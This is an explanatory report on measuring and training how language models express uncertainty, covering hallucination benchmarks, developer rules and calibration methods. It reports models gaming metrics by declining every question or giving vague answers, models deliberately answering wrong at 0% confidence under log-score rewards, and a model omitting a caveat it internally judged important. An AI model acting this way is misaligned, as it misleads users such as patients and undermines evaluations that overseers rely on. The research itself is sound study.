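Some measures of hallucination are easy to game, because a developer can eliminate wrong answers by training a model to decline every question. *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, without web search. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. In results for the first version of the test, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Such a model knows few of the answers, so it must have declined, or only partly answered, nearly all the questions.

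Declining at the right time may even be easier for a small model. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A model with no knowledge of Māori can say so, whereas one with a little has to work out whether that is enough to answer.

For this reason, the firm's main measure is a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This is the t/(1−t) rule with a threshold of 50%. A model that declines every question gets 0, so it scores higher only than models that are wrong more often than right.

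The same problem can arise in training. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, can't tell which of its answers are right, and receives a penalty of 3 for each wrong one. It loses an average of 0.6 points per question it answers, so it gets the highest reward by never answering. A penalty can teach a model to abstain selectively only to the extent that the model can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. One alternative is to reward accurate statements of confidence, which lets the model give an answer while reporting low confidence in it.

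A model could also avoid some penalties by being vague, because the current version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), doesn't penalize partial answers. Graders also have to decide how to treat a reply such as "I'm not sure, but possibly 500 mg twice daily". If the dose is wrong and they count the reply as an abstention, the model avoids the penalty even though it still gave the patient the wrong dose.

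### What developers' rules require

The documents OpenAI and Anthropic publish on how their models should behave both favour admitting uncertainty. OpenAI says its Model Spec favours indicating uncertainty or asking for clarification over giving confident information that may be wrong. The first version, from May 2024, ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer, and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, a model that is probably wrong about a dose should decline to give it rather than give it with a hedge.

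In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks its Claude models to acknowledge uncertainty when relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than they have, so too much hedging also breaks the rule. In its automated tests of model behaviour, Anthropic counts overly hedged answers on controversial topics as a fault.

Models don't reliably follow these rules. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's tests before release, Anthropic says it found a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, reports something similar. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text, investigators found cases in which Mythos 5.1 left out a caveat that it had internally treated as important.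 They mostly examined an early version of the model and conversations that monitoring had already marked as concerning, so the finding doesn't show how common this is. But it does suggest that some warnings are missing because the model didn't mention a doubt it had detected.

### How often current models decline and err

Models do much better on tests that penalize wrong answers than they did a year ago. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that leading models had net scores only slightly above 0, the score for declining every question. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest score on the October 2026 version of the test, 54. That version is harder for most models because the firm removed questions that had become too easy.

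Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but a lower net score of 46, so it must have been wrong on about 22% of the questions and declined or partly answered about 10%. The second column shows the breakdown for Gemini 4 Carbon, calculated similarly from its net score and its hallucination rate of 11%.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | about 59% |
| Wrong | about 22% | about 5% |
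| Declined or partly answered | about 10% | about 37% |
| Share of full answers that were right | about 76% | about 93% |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, but on more than two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right, it guessed wrong instead of declining. A lay user had much better reason to believe a full answer from Gemini 4 Carbon. Fable 5.1 comes out ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one. Neither model was told about a penalty of 3, and either might have declined more often if it had been. The test also uses difficult questions and no web search, so both models probably make fewer errors on the questions people usually ask.

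Newer models aren't always more cautious. On the public part of the same benchmark, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. The net score hardly changed, because each extra right answer offsets an extra wrong one. But for a patient asking about doses, an extra wrong answer would do more harm than an extra right one would do good. Anthropic has since upgraded both 5.1 models (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

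For its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI reran conversations in which users had pointed out factual errors by earlier models. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was much less likely to repeat the error the user had noticed. The questions are realistic, but OpenAI gives no abstention rate for them, so readers can't tell whether Astra knew more answers or declined more questions.

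OpenAI's headline figures have also changed after publication. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of the launch announcement and found that Astra's published hallucination rate changed from 4.2% to 2% within hours, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would reflect its best estimate of performance. Astra's 2% is also not comparable with Gemini 4 Carbon's 11%, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Measured that way, o4-mini's error rate on SimpleQA would be 99% instead of 75%.

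A different test in the system card measured whether a model admits it couldn't do what the user asked. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally need a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol left this out of its final message ten times as often as Astra did. This kind of admission is easier to train than a warning about a wrong dose, because the developer knows the tool is missing and can penalize every answer that hides it.

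## Training a model to state a numerical confidence

An assistant that is 60% sure of a patient's labetalol dose can give the dose and say it has about a 60% chance of being right, instead of stating it flatly or declining to answer. The patient then has an answer and a reason to check it, provided the number is accurate. Without special training, the number is usually inaccurate because most models state high confidence in nearly everything.

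### Learning from average accuracy

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) made an early attempt to train this skill in GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. They chose arithmetic because GPT-3 was much worse at it than people are, so copying the way people express confidence would not have helped.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" divided arithmetic into many narrow types of question and had GPT-3 answer 100 questions of each type. If GPT-3 got 40 right, all 100 answers were labelled "40%". Supervised fine-tuning then taught GPT-3 to produce these labels. The labels were crude, because GPT-3 might be certain that 10 × 10 = 100, but the answer would get a low label if the model failed most multiplications of two-digit numbers.

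To see whether the skill transferred, the researchers trained GPT-3 on addition and subtraction and tested it on other questions. On questions with several right answers, such as naming any prime number below 208, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.22, compared with 0.34 for a fixed confidence chosen to suit the training questions. On multiplication and division, GPT-3 scored 0.155, no better than the fixed confidence, which scored 0.153.

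Lin and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning with a proper scoring rule would be more principled, but supervised fine-tuning was easier to do with OpenAI's tools. Several groups have since tried the reinforcement learning approach.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, developed a method called RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. For each training question, the model writes four things in order:

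1. its reasoning
2. its answer
3. an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer
4. a confidence, q, between 0 and 1.

A program compares the answer with the known right one and sets "correctness" to 1 or 0. The reward is

correctness − (q − correctness)².

The squared term is the Brier score for a single answer. Developers usually train reasoning models on correctness alone, in which case the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. With the extra term, it matters a good deal:

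| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the model has a 70% chance of being right about the dose. If it states 70%, it earns an average of 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. If it states 100%, it earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40, and if it states 50%, it earns 0.45.

A model that states confidence q in an answer with probability p of being right earns an average reward of p² − (q − p)². The subtracted part is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns p², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward is highest when a model gives its most probable answer and states the true probability that it is correct.

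A model could predict its own performance perfectly by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence, but that would score 0. An honest attempt with probability p of being right scores p² on average, which is higher whenever the model has any chance of being right.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the model will detect every error. Suppose the model answers 100 questions about drug doses and gets 90 right, but can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. Its best policy is to state 90% confidence on all 100, including the ten it gets wrong.

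### When failing on purpose pays

The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, adds ln q to the reward for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the stated confidence. The penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as q approaches 100%. It is 4.6 points at 99% confidence and 6.9 points at 99.9%.

If a developer adds 1 point for correctness to the logarithmic score, a model can do better by answering wrong on purpose. A model with a 50% chance of being right earns an average of 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, when it gives its best answer and honestly reports 50% confidence. If it gives a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, it earns ln 1, which is 0.

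Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, calculate that with this reward, a model earns more by failing deliberately whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. To prevent this, the penalty for inaccurate confidence must be limited and also small enough relative to the reward for being right. The Brier score limits the penalty, but if the developer doubles its weight, an honest answer with probability p of being right earns an average of p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 50%.

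Damani and colleagues saw this failure in a toy task where a model saw at most five draws from five options and had to predict the next one. The model trained with the log score almost always gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence, so it had perfect calibration but got nothing right. The model trained with the Brier score got 34% right and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02.

Results on realistic questions are mixed. Damani and colleagues found no deliberate failure when they trained a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two passages. Tan and colleagues did find it in a model with 3 billion parameters on a harder version of HotpotQA. Training with the log score gave an accuracy of 20% on the easiest questions and 2% on the hardest, compared with 63% and 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. By the end of training,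 the model sometimes replied "Unknown" with 0% confidence, and it was giving up on many questions it could have got right. Reducing the weight of the log score to about a fifth prevented the problem.

A developer may want a reward that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, since overstating confidence in a drug dose is usually more dangerous than understating it. Tan and colleagues designed rewards that do this without letting a model score higher by failing on purpose. With one of them, a model that has a 70% chance of being right loses an average of about 0.13 points by stating 90% instead of 70%, but only about 0.05 by stating 50%. With the Brier reward, it loses 0.04 in both cases. Models trained with the more cautious rewards tended to state lower confidence, but the most cautious reward also cut accuracy from 53% to 33% on the easiest problems in one mathematics set, which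 the theory doesn't predict.

### How well RLCR works

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight passages. For a third of the questions, they removed one of the two passages needed for the answer, and for another third they removed both, so low confidence was often justified.

They compared RLCR with the same model trained only for correctness, both on its own and with a separate error detector. One detector was a linear probe on the model's activations, and another was a second 7-billion-parameter model that read each question and answer and estimated the chance that the answer was right. They tested everything on HotpotQA and six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

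| Source of the confidence | ECE on HotpotQA | AUROC on HotpotQA | ECE on unfamiliar tasks | AUROC on unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained for correctness only | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model with a probe | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Same model with a second model as detector | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Model trained with RLCR | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% compared with 63.0%). It did not require running a second model.

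Most of the improvement came from lowering confidence in general. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% for every answer would have scored about 0.24. The model also learned to separate its right answers from its wrong ones, though not very well (AUROC 0.69).

On unfamiliar tasks, the model's stated confidence still ranked its answers well by how likely they were to be correct, but the percentages were off by about 21 points on average and still tended to be too high. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same question and added up the confidence in each distinct answer, the total was often more than 100%. A model might be 70% confident in a dose of 100 mg on one attempt and 60% confident in 200 mg on the next. An assistant could still use such scores to decide when to show a warning, but showing users the scores themselves would be misleading.

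Averages can also make a model look well calibrated by accident. The model trained only for correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence in every answer. It got about 90% of the common-sense questions right, so its confidence roughly matched its accuracy there, even though it had no ability to judge its answers.

The reward mattered much more than the written analysis of possible errors. When the researchers told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. When they had the other model write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

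The results are weaker in some other settings. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model, RLCR reduced ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23. In mathematics, RLCR matched the second-model detector on ECE, at 0.10, but ranked answers less well, with an AUROC of 0.67 compared with 0.78. It matched the detector on this measure too when the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 examples of careful analysis.

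A separate group found that RLCR can also reduce accuracy. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained models on mathematics and found that, compared with a reward for correctness only, RLCR reduced accuracy from 56.9% to 54.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 59.5% to 52.1% for a Llama model. Their method also asks the model for its confidence in its reasoning. It penalizes the model if that confidence is high when the answer is wrong, or if it differs from the model's confidence in the answer when the answer is right. This recovered most of the lost accuracy for Qwen and more than half for Llama. On unfamiliar tasks, it also reduced ECE from 0.20 to 0.16 for Qwen and from 0.28 to 0.19 for Llama, but did not improve AUROC for either model.

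### Training only the confidence

A developer can avoid the risk of deliberate failure by preventing the reward from changing the answer. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) have the model answer first, then treat that answer as fixed and train only the step in which the model rates its confidence in the answer from 0 to 10. This makes the log score safe to use, because the model can no longer earn more by answering badly. *Rewarding Doubt* also caps the penalty, since a wrong answer rated 10 would otherwise lose infinitely many points.

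Training Llama-3-8B to state a numerical confidence on trivia questions cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.35 to 0.02. Its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63%. A probe on the model's activations had an equally low ECE but a lower AUROC, 0.82. Agreement among repeated answers also had an AUROC of 0.82, but took several times as much computation.

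The researchers then tested the trivia-trained model on multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which are closer to the labetalol case. ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11, and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. The probe transferred much less well, with an AUROC of 0.55. On common-sense questions, the trained model ranked its answers better than before but was no better calibrated. So training on trivia gave the model some ability to judge its medical answers, but much less than it had on trivia.

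Evidence is mixed on whether to train the confidence alone or together with the answer. Damani and colleagues tested a version of the separate approach with a Brier reward, and its confidence scores separated correct from incorrect HotpotQA answers much less well than RLCR's (AUROC 0.53 vs. 0.69). Wang and colleagues compared RLCR with Rewarding Doubt on Qwen3-8B after training on mathematics. RLCR was slightly better calibrated on mathematics (ECE 0.14 vs. 0.17) but worse on other subjects (0.31 vs. 0.24).

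*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to state its confidence without using reinforcement learning. When a model is about to state its confidence, it assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100. ConfTuner's loss is the average of the squared errors that these numbers would produce, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose the model puts 80% of its probability on "90" and 20% on "50". If the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.8 × 0.81 + 0.2 × 0.25, or about 0.70. If it is right, the loss is about 0.06. Fine-tuning reduces this loss. Li and colleagues prove that the average loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

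The method needs only 2,000 questions with one answer each, and training took four minutes on four graphics processors. Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other question sets.

| Model | Average ECE before | Average ECE after | Average AUROC before | Average AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
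| Ministral-8B | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Qwen remained badly overconfident even on HotpotQA, where its ECE fell only from 0.63 to 0.42. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Llama's AUROC was 0.57, barely better than chance. A model that has learned a popular falsehood from its training text may repeat it every time, and the internal signs of doubt that confidence training relies on are then weak.

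A model trained with ConfTuner can also rate answers from another model that outsiders can't retrain. When the trained Llama model rated GPT-4o's answers, its average ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own ratings, although it ranked them only slightly better. Prompting is another option for closed models. In *REHEARSE*, Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of their own scores in a 50-round confidence game and told them to reason step by step. Average ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.13, but step-by-step reasoning alone reduced it to 0.17.

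### Why training rarely tries low numbers

Wang and colleagues identified one reason why models trained by reinforcement learning remain overconfident. They had three recent open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, answer mathematics problems and state their confidence. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 50%, and nearly all the rest had one of a few high values, even when the answer was wrong.

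This limits what a model can learn from a reward, because in reinforcement learning it learns only from the responses it generates. Suppose the right confidence for a hard problem is 30%, but the model states 30% only 1% of the time. If it makes eight attempts at the problem, the chance that any of them states 30% is only about 8%. In the other 92% of cases, the model doesn't receive the high reward it would have earned for stating 30%.

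Training is also slow to change how often a model states a number it rarely uses. Wang and colleagues prove that the average push towards a given number is proportional to how often the model already states it. If the model chooses only between 95% and 30%, the push towards 30% is about 25 times weaker when it states 30% in 1% of its responses than when it does so in half of them. ConfTuner uses the probabilities of all the numbers, whether or not the model states them, but by the same arithmetic its push towards a rare number is just as weak.

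RLCR did not solve this problem in Qwen3-8B. During training, the model's ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve, because the model only shifted among the confidence values it usually gave. Wang and colleagues then compared the trained model's results on two mathematics tests and found that accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. Someone reading the model's confidence would have had little idea how much less reliable the model's answers were on the harder problems.

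### Widening the range before reinforcement learning

Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that gets the model to use the whole range of confidence before reinforcement learning begins. It has four steps:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks each answer right or wrong.
2. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the correctness of that response. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, the target is 65% for its right answers and 15% for its wrong ones.
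3. The researchers select an equal number of responses for each target value. Without this step, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, because the model gets many questions right every time or wrong every time.
4. The model learns the target confidence from all the selected responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the right ones. It can then learn to doubt its errors without learning to make more of them.

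The targets in the second step combine the question's success rate with the correctness of each response. The model learns which questions are hard from the first, and learns to tell good attempts from bad ones from the second. The average target for a question still equals its success rate, since 0.3 × 65% + 0.7 × 15% = 30%. Selecting equal numbers in the third step disturbs this equality, but the researchers found that calibration was about as good with the selection as without it.

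Lin and colleagues had also used success rates as labels, but they averaged them across each type of question. CalibSFT uses a separate rate for each question and then adjusts it for each answer.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on eight sets of mathematics problems, similar to the training questions, and eight sets on other subjects. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR:

| Test | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
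|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | RLCR | 65.3% | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Other subjects | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Other subjects | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT also improved the average calibration and ranking of the four other reinforcement learning methods tested, including Rewarding Doubt. It also made the model's confidence a better guide to the difficulty of a subject. The correlation between RLCR's mean confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.96 across the eight mathematics sets and from 0.51 to 0.73 across the other eight.

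CalibSFT alone lowered the model's AUROC on other subjects from 0.66 to 0.61, so reinforcement learning is still necessary.

Even the combination leaves a large error on unfamiliar subjects. The five methods' ECEs there ranged from 0.24 to 0.48 before the repair and from 0.17 to 0.19 after it. This suggests that the narrow starting range caused much of the difference between the methods, and that the remaining error has another cause. One likely cause is that all five learned only from mathematics problems, so training on more varied questions might help more than changing the reward again.

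### The need for an answer key

All these methods, including the confidence game, require a developer to know whether the model's answers to a set of questions are right. Checking answers is easy for arithmetic and fairly easy for trivia, but automatic grading can still produce errors. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics training to problems with numerical answers, because grading errors on other problems can make training unstable.

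Grading errors could be dangerous in medicine. For trivia questions, Bani-Harouni and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the official one. Under this rule, "500 mg twice daily" would be marked correct when the right answer is "100 mg twice daily", because three of the four words match. A model trained on drug doses with this grader would learn to be confident in a fivefold overdose. Developers would need a stricter check, which is feasible because they could compare doses with those listed in prescribing information.

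Many questions from lay users, such as whether a headache needs urgent attention or whether to sign a lease, have no answer key. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that another language model could grade the answers. But the model being trained would then learn to predict the grader's verdict, and if both models made the same mistake about a drug dose, training would increase the trained model's confidence in the wrong dose.

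An answer may also be partly right. A reply about labetalol might give the correct starting dose but the wrong maximum, and the patient can't tell from a single percentage which number to check. Tan and colleagues leave partial credit to future work, along with the question of what a model should do when a question doesn't contain enough information. It could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or guess with a confidence near 0% and explain what is missing.

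For now, developers have to train on questions with known answers and rely on the skill transferring to other questions. The studies above tested transfer only on questions that also had known answers, so they don't show how accurate a model's confidence would be when the model advises someone about a headache or a lease.

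## Training hedged wording that readers interpret correctly

A hedge can show a patient which part of an answer to check, whereas a single percentage for the whole answer can't. In an answer about labetalol, for example, the model might write, "Treatment usually starts at 100 mg twice daily, but I'm less sure about the maximum." This only works if the model hedges the claims it is likely to have got wrong and the patient understands how much doubt the words express.

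### Hedges unrelated to errors

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, measured how well models' wording separates right answers from wrong ones. They collected people's ratings of how confident various hedged sentences sounded, trained a small program to predict the ratings, and ran it on models' answers to SimpleQA, counting a refusal as zero confidence. These are the AUROCs:

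| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks for hedges when uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.76 | 0.81 |

With an ordinary prompt, GPT-5's wording distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance. When the researchers asked for a numerical confidence rating instead, its AUROC was 0.72, so the model had information about its errors that its wording didn't convey. Newer models have since replaced all four models in the study, but this gap is a good reason to train the wording separately.

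Models also use the same hedge for different amounts of doubt. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they calculated how consistent a model's repeated answers were, on average, when it used that hedge. For example, if GPT-5 attached "I think" to claims that 80% of its repeated answers supported, then "I think" would mean 80% for GPT-5, whatever it means to people.

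These private meanings were fairly stable on new questions of the same kind, where GPT-5's consistency differed from the expected figure by an average of 11 percentage points, compared with 26 points on other kinds of question. A user who had learned from trivia questions how to interpret "I think" from GPT-5 would therefore misjudge it on other subjects.

Most models ranked their phrases in a similar order from one task to another, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out unhedged sentences, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With models like these, a reader can learn something from whether a sentence is hedged, but not much from whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly".

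Tone and detail convey confidence too. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) found that models often supported trivia answers with invented memories, such as having seen a film in the theatre. Someone who doesn't know the answer may take such details as a sign of expertise. Adding "I think" to a wrong drug dose may therefore do little to warn the user if the next sentence gives a convincing but false explanation of how doctors chose it.

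### What readers take a hedge to mean

To choose the right words, a developer needs to know what probability people attach to them. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined several psychological studies into a table of 115 phrases, averaging 336 ratings per phrase. In the table, "impossible" corresponds to 0%, "tossup" to 50% and "definite" to 99%.

When Duan and colleagues used this table to interpret answers from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, the hedges predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight tests. In the eighth, GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, they did worse than chance. The results were mixed partly because models often use words such as "possible" when they are much more certain than a person using the same words would be.

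Duan and colleagues learn a separate table for each model from its record of right and wrong answers. A program can use the table to interpret the model's hedges about as well as methods that need many samples. But a patient will read "possible" in the ordinary way, so an assistant for lay users has to change its words to suit the reader.

Tables that match hedges to probabilities disagree even when they are based on human ratings. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) took the hedges for its training method from a meta-analysis by Vogel and colleagues. *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) used older figures from Wallsten to score the hedges in model-written biographies.

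| Phrase | Eikema and colleagues | Band and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Almost impossible | 10–20% | 5% |
| Unlikely | 20–30% | 15% |
| Possible | 40–55% | 30% |
| Likely | 55–70% | 75% |

A model trained on the left-hand column would use "possible" for a dose it gave a 50% chance of being right, and a reader who interprets the word as in the right-hand column would take it to mean 30%.

These are averages, and individual readers differ more. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings of 10,000 hedged sentences. They kept only the 12,762 ratings, about a quarter, that fell within one standard deviation of their most reliable raters' average for that level of confidence. Some of the discarded ratings came from careless workers, but Tao and colleagues accept that people also disagree. They consider both 30% and 70% reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple". Their final set of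 1,622 sentences therefore understates how much readers disagree, and a model that matches it perfectly will still mislead many people.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a survey of this research, argues that most work on language models overlooks how people communicate uncertainty and the biases that affect how they interpret it.

### Matching the facts or the model's own doubt

A developer can train a model's hedges to match either its accuracy or its internal uncertainty. Hedges match accuracy when claims the model calls "likely" are right about as often as readers expect. Training numerical confidence has the same goal. Matching hedges to internal uncertainty, which researchers usually estimate from how much the model's repeated answers vary, is called faithful calibration.

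When a model repeats the same error across samples, its wording can faithfully reflect its confidence even though the answer is wrong. If all ten sampled answers give 500 mg as the starting dose of labetalol, a faithful answer would present that dose as certain. It would get a perfect score for faithfulness, even though the dose is five times the right amount for the patient.

They can also differ in the other direction. Suppose only five of the ten samples say 100 mg, but the developer has found that answers with this much agreement are right 80% of the time. A faithful model would call the dose "possible", and a model trained to match the facts would call it "quite likely".

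Faithful hedges reflect how much a model's answers vary, but a patient wants to know whether the dose is right. These hedges help only to the extent that variation predicts error. They miss errors that the model makes consistently, which make up a growing share of mistakes in larger models.

Methods that measure agreement among a model's sampled answers don't need an answer key. A developer can sample ten answers to a question about a headache or a lease and see how far they agree, without knowing which is right. Developers can therefore train on many questions where rewards for accurate numerical confidence can't be used.

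### Faithful Uncertainty Tuning

Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, creates training examples from the model's own answers:

1. The model answers a question, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program splits the answer into separate claims.
3. For each claim, another model finds the share of the first model's other answers that don't contradict it. This is the confidence in that claim.
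4. The program looks up a hedge for that confidence in a table.
5. A language model works the hedge into the sentence.

Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to write the hedge itself, without sampling ten answers each time a patient asks a question. The researchers used ten answers to each of 5,654 questions from PopQA, which covers little-known people and works. They skipped the second step because nearly all the answers made only one claim.

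To measure faithfulness, they had GPT-5 judge how certain each claim sounded and compared this with the model's actual consistency. They averaged the results separately for each level of consistency, so a model can't score well by always sounding certain on questions where its answers usually agree. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 means the wording is unrelated to the model's uncertainty.

OLMo2 13B, an open model, scored 0.52 on PopQA before training, 0.58 when the prompt asked for hedges and 0.78 after training. The trained model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9% on PopQA and by 3.3 percentage points on one of the other sets. Adding a phrase such as "It is likely" after the answer worked less well than putting the hedge inside the sentence.

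These scores don't show that people would understand the hedges. For example, one of the trained model's answers was "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us." Elsley is the model's best guess, and "unlikely" expresses its low confidence in that guess. Most readers would probably think the sentence means that somebody else directed the film.

This is common on PopQA, where 54% of the trained model's answers had a hedge in one of the two lowest categories, "impossible" and "almost impossible". If the model handled drug doses this way and only 15% of its samples gave the correct 100 mg, it might say "It is almost impossible that the starting dose is 100 mg", which would steer the patient away from the right dose. "My best guess is 100 mg, but I'm very unsure" expresses the same doubt without denying the answer.

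Eikema and colleagues also tried a completely different list of hedges, with "maybe" in place of "possible" and "good chance" in place of "quite likely". Faithfulness was slightly higher, at 0.80, but they had given GPT-5 examples of what the new phrases were supposed to mean. Real users don't get such examples, so the result shows that the model can learn different lists, but not that readers would understand them equally well.

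### Scoring each sentence before choosing the words

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) treats estimating doubt and wording it as separate problems. Its method, RLMF, trains a model to give every sentence a numerical confidence score. Another model then turns the scores into hedges.

In the first stage, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer earns a higher reward when its confidence in each sentence matches how consistently the other answers support that sentence. The reward also depends on whether the answer is correct, how well its confidence matches its correctness, and whether it follows the right format. Checking correctness requires an answer key, which Faithful Uncertainty Tuning does not need. Reinforcement learning then makes answers with above-average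 rewards more likely.

What is new is that the model also has to judge its own performance. After each answer, it predicts what share of its sentence scores are close to its actual consistency. If an answer is more faithful than the group's average, the training multiplies its advantage in faithfulness by

1 + (1 − (predicted share − actual share)²).

Suppose an answer has four sentences and three of their scores are close, so the actual share is 0.75. The factor is 2 if the model predicted 0.75 and 1.75 if it predicted 0.25. Good answers therefore get the most weight when the model judged their quality accurately, although even a judgment that is far off reduces the weight only modestly. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no extra weight, however well the model judged them.

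In the second stage, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the answer with hedges that match each confidence score, following instructions about style and audience. If the scores were 95% for the starting dose of labetalol and 50% for the maximum dose, the rewritten answer could state the starting dose plainly and say that the maximum needs checking. A developer can change the wording for different users without repeating the reinforcement learning.

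Liu and colleagues trained the models on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested them on ten sets of questions, including mathematics and science. These are the average faithfulness scores, on a refined version of the scale above:

| Training or prompting | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Specialised prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the extra weight | 0.77 | 0.51 |
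| RLMF, numerical confidence | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Very little faithfulness was lost in the rewriting. With the specialised prompt, the much larger GPT-5 scored only 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70.

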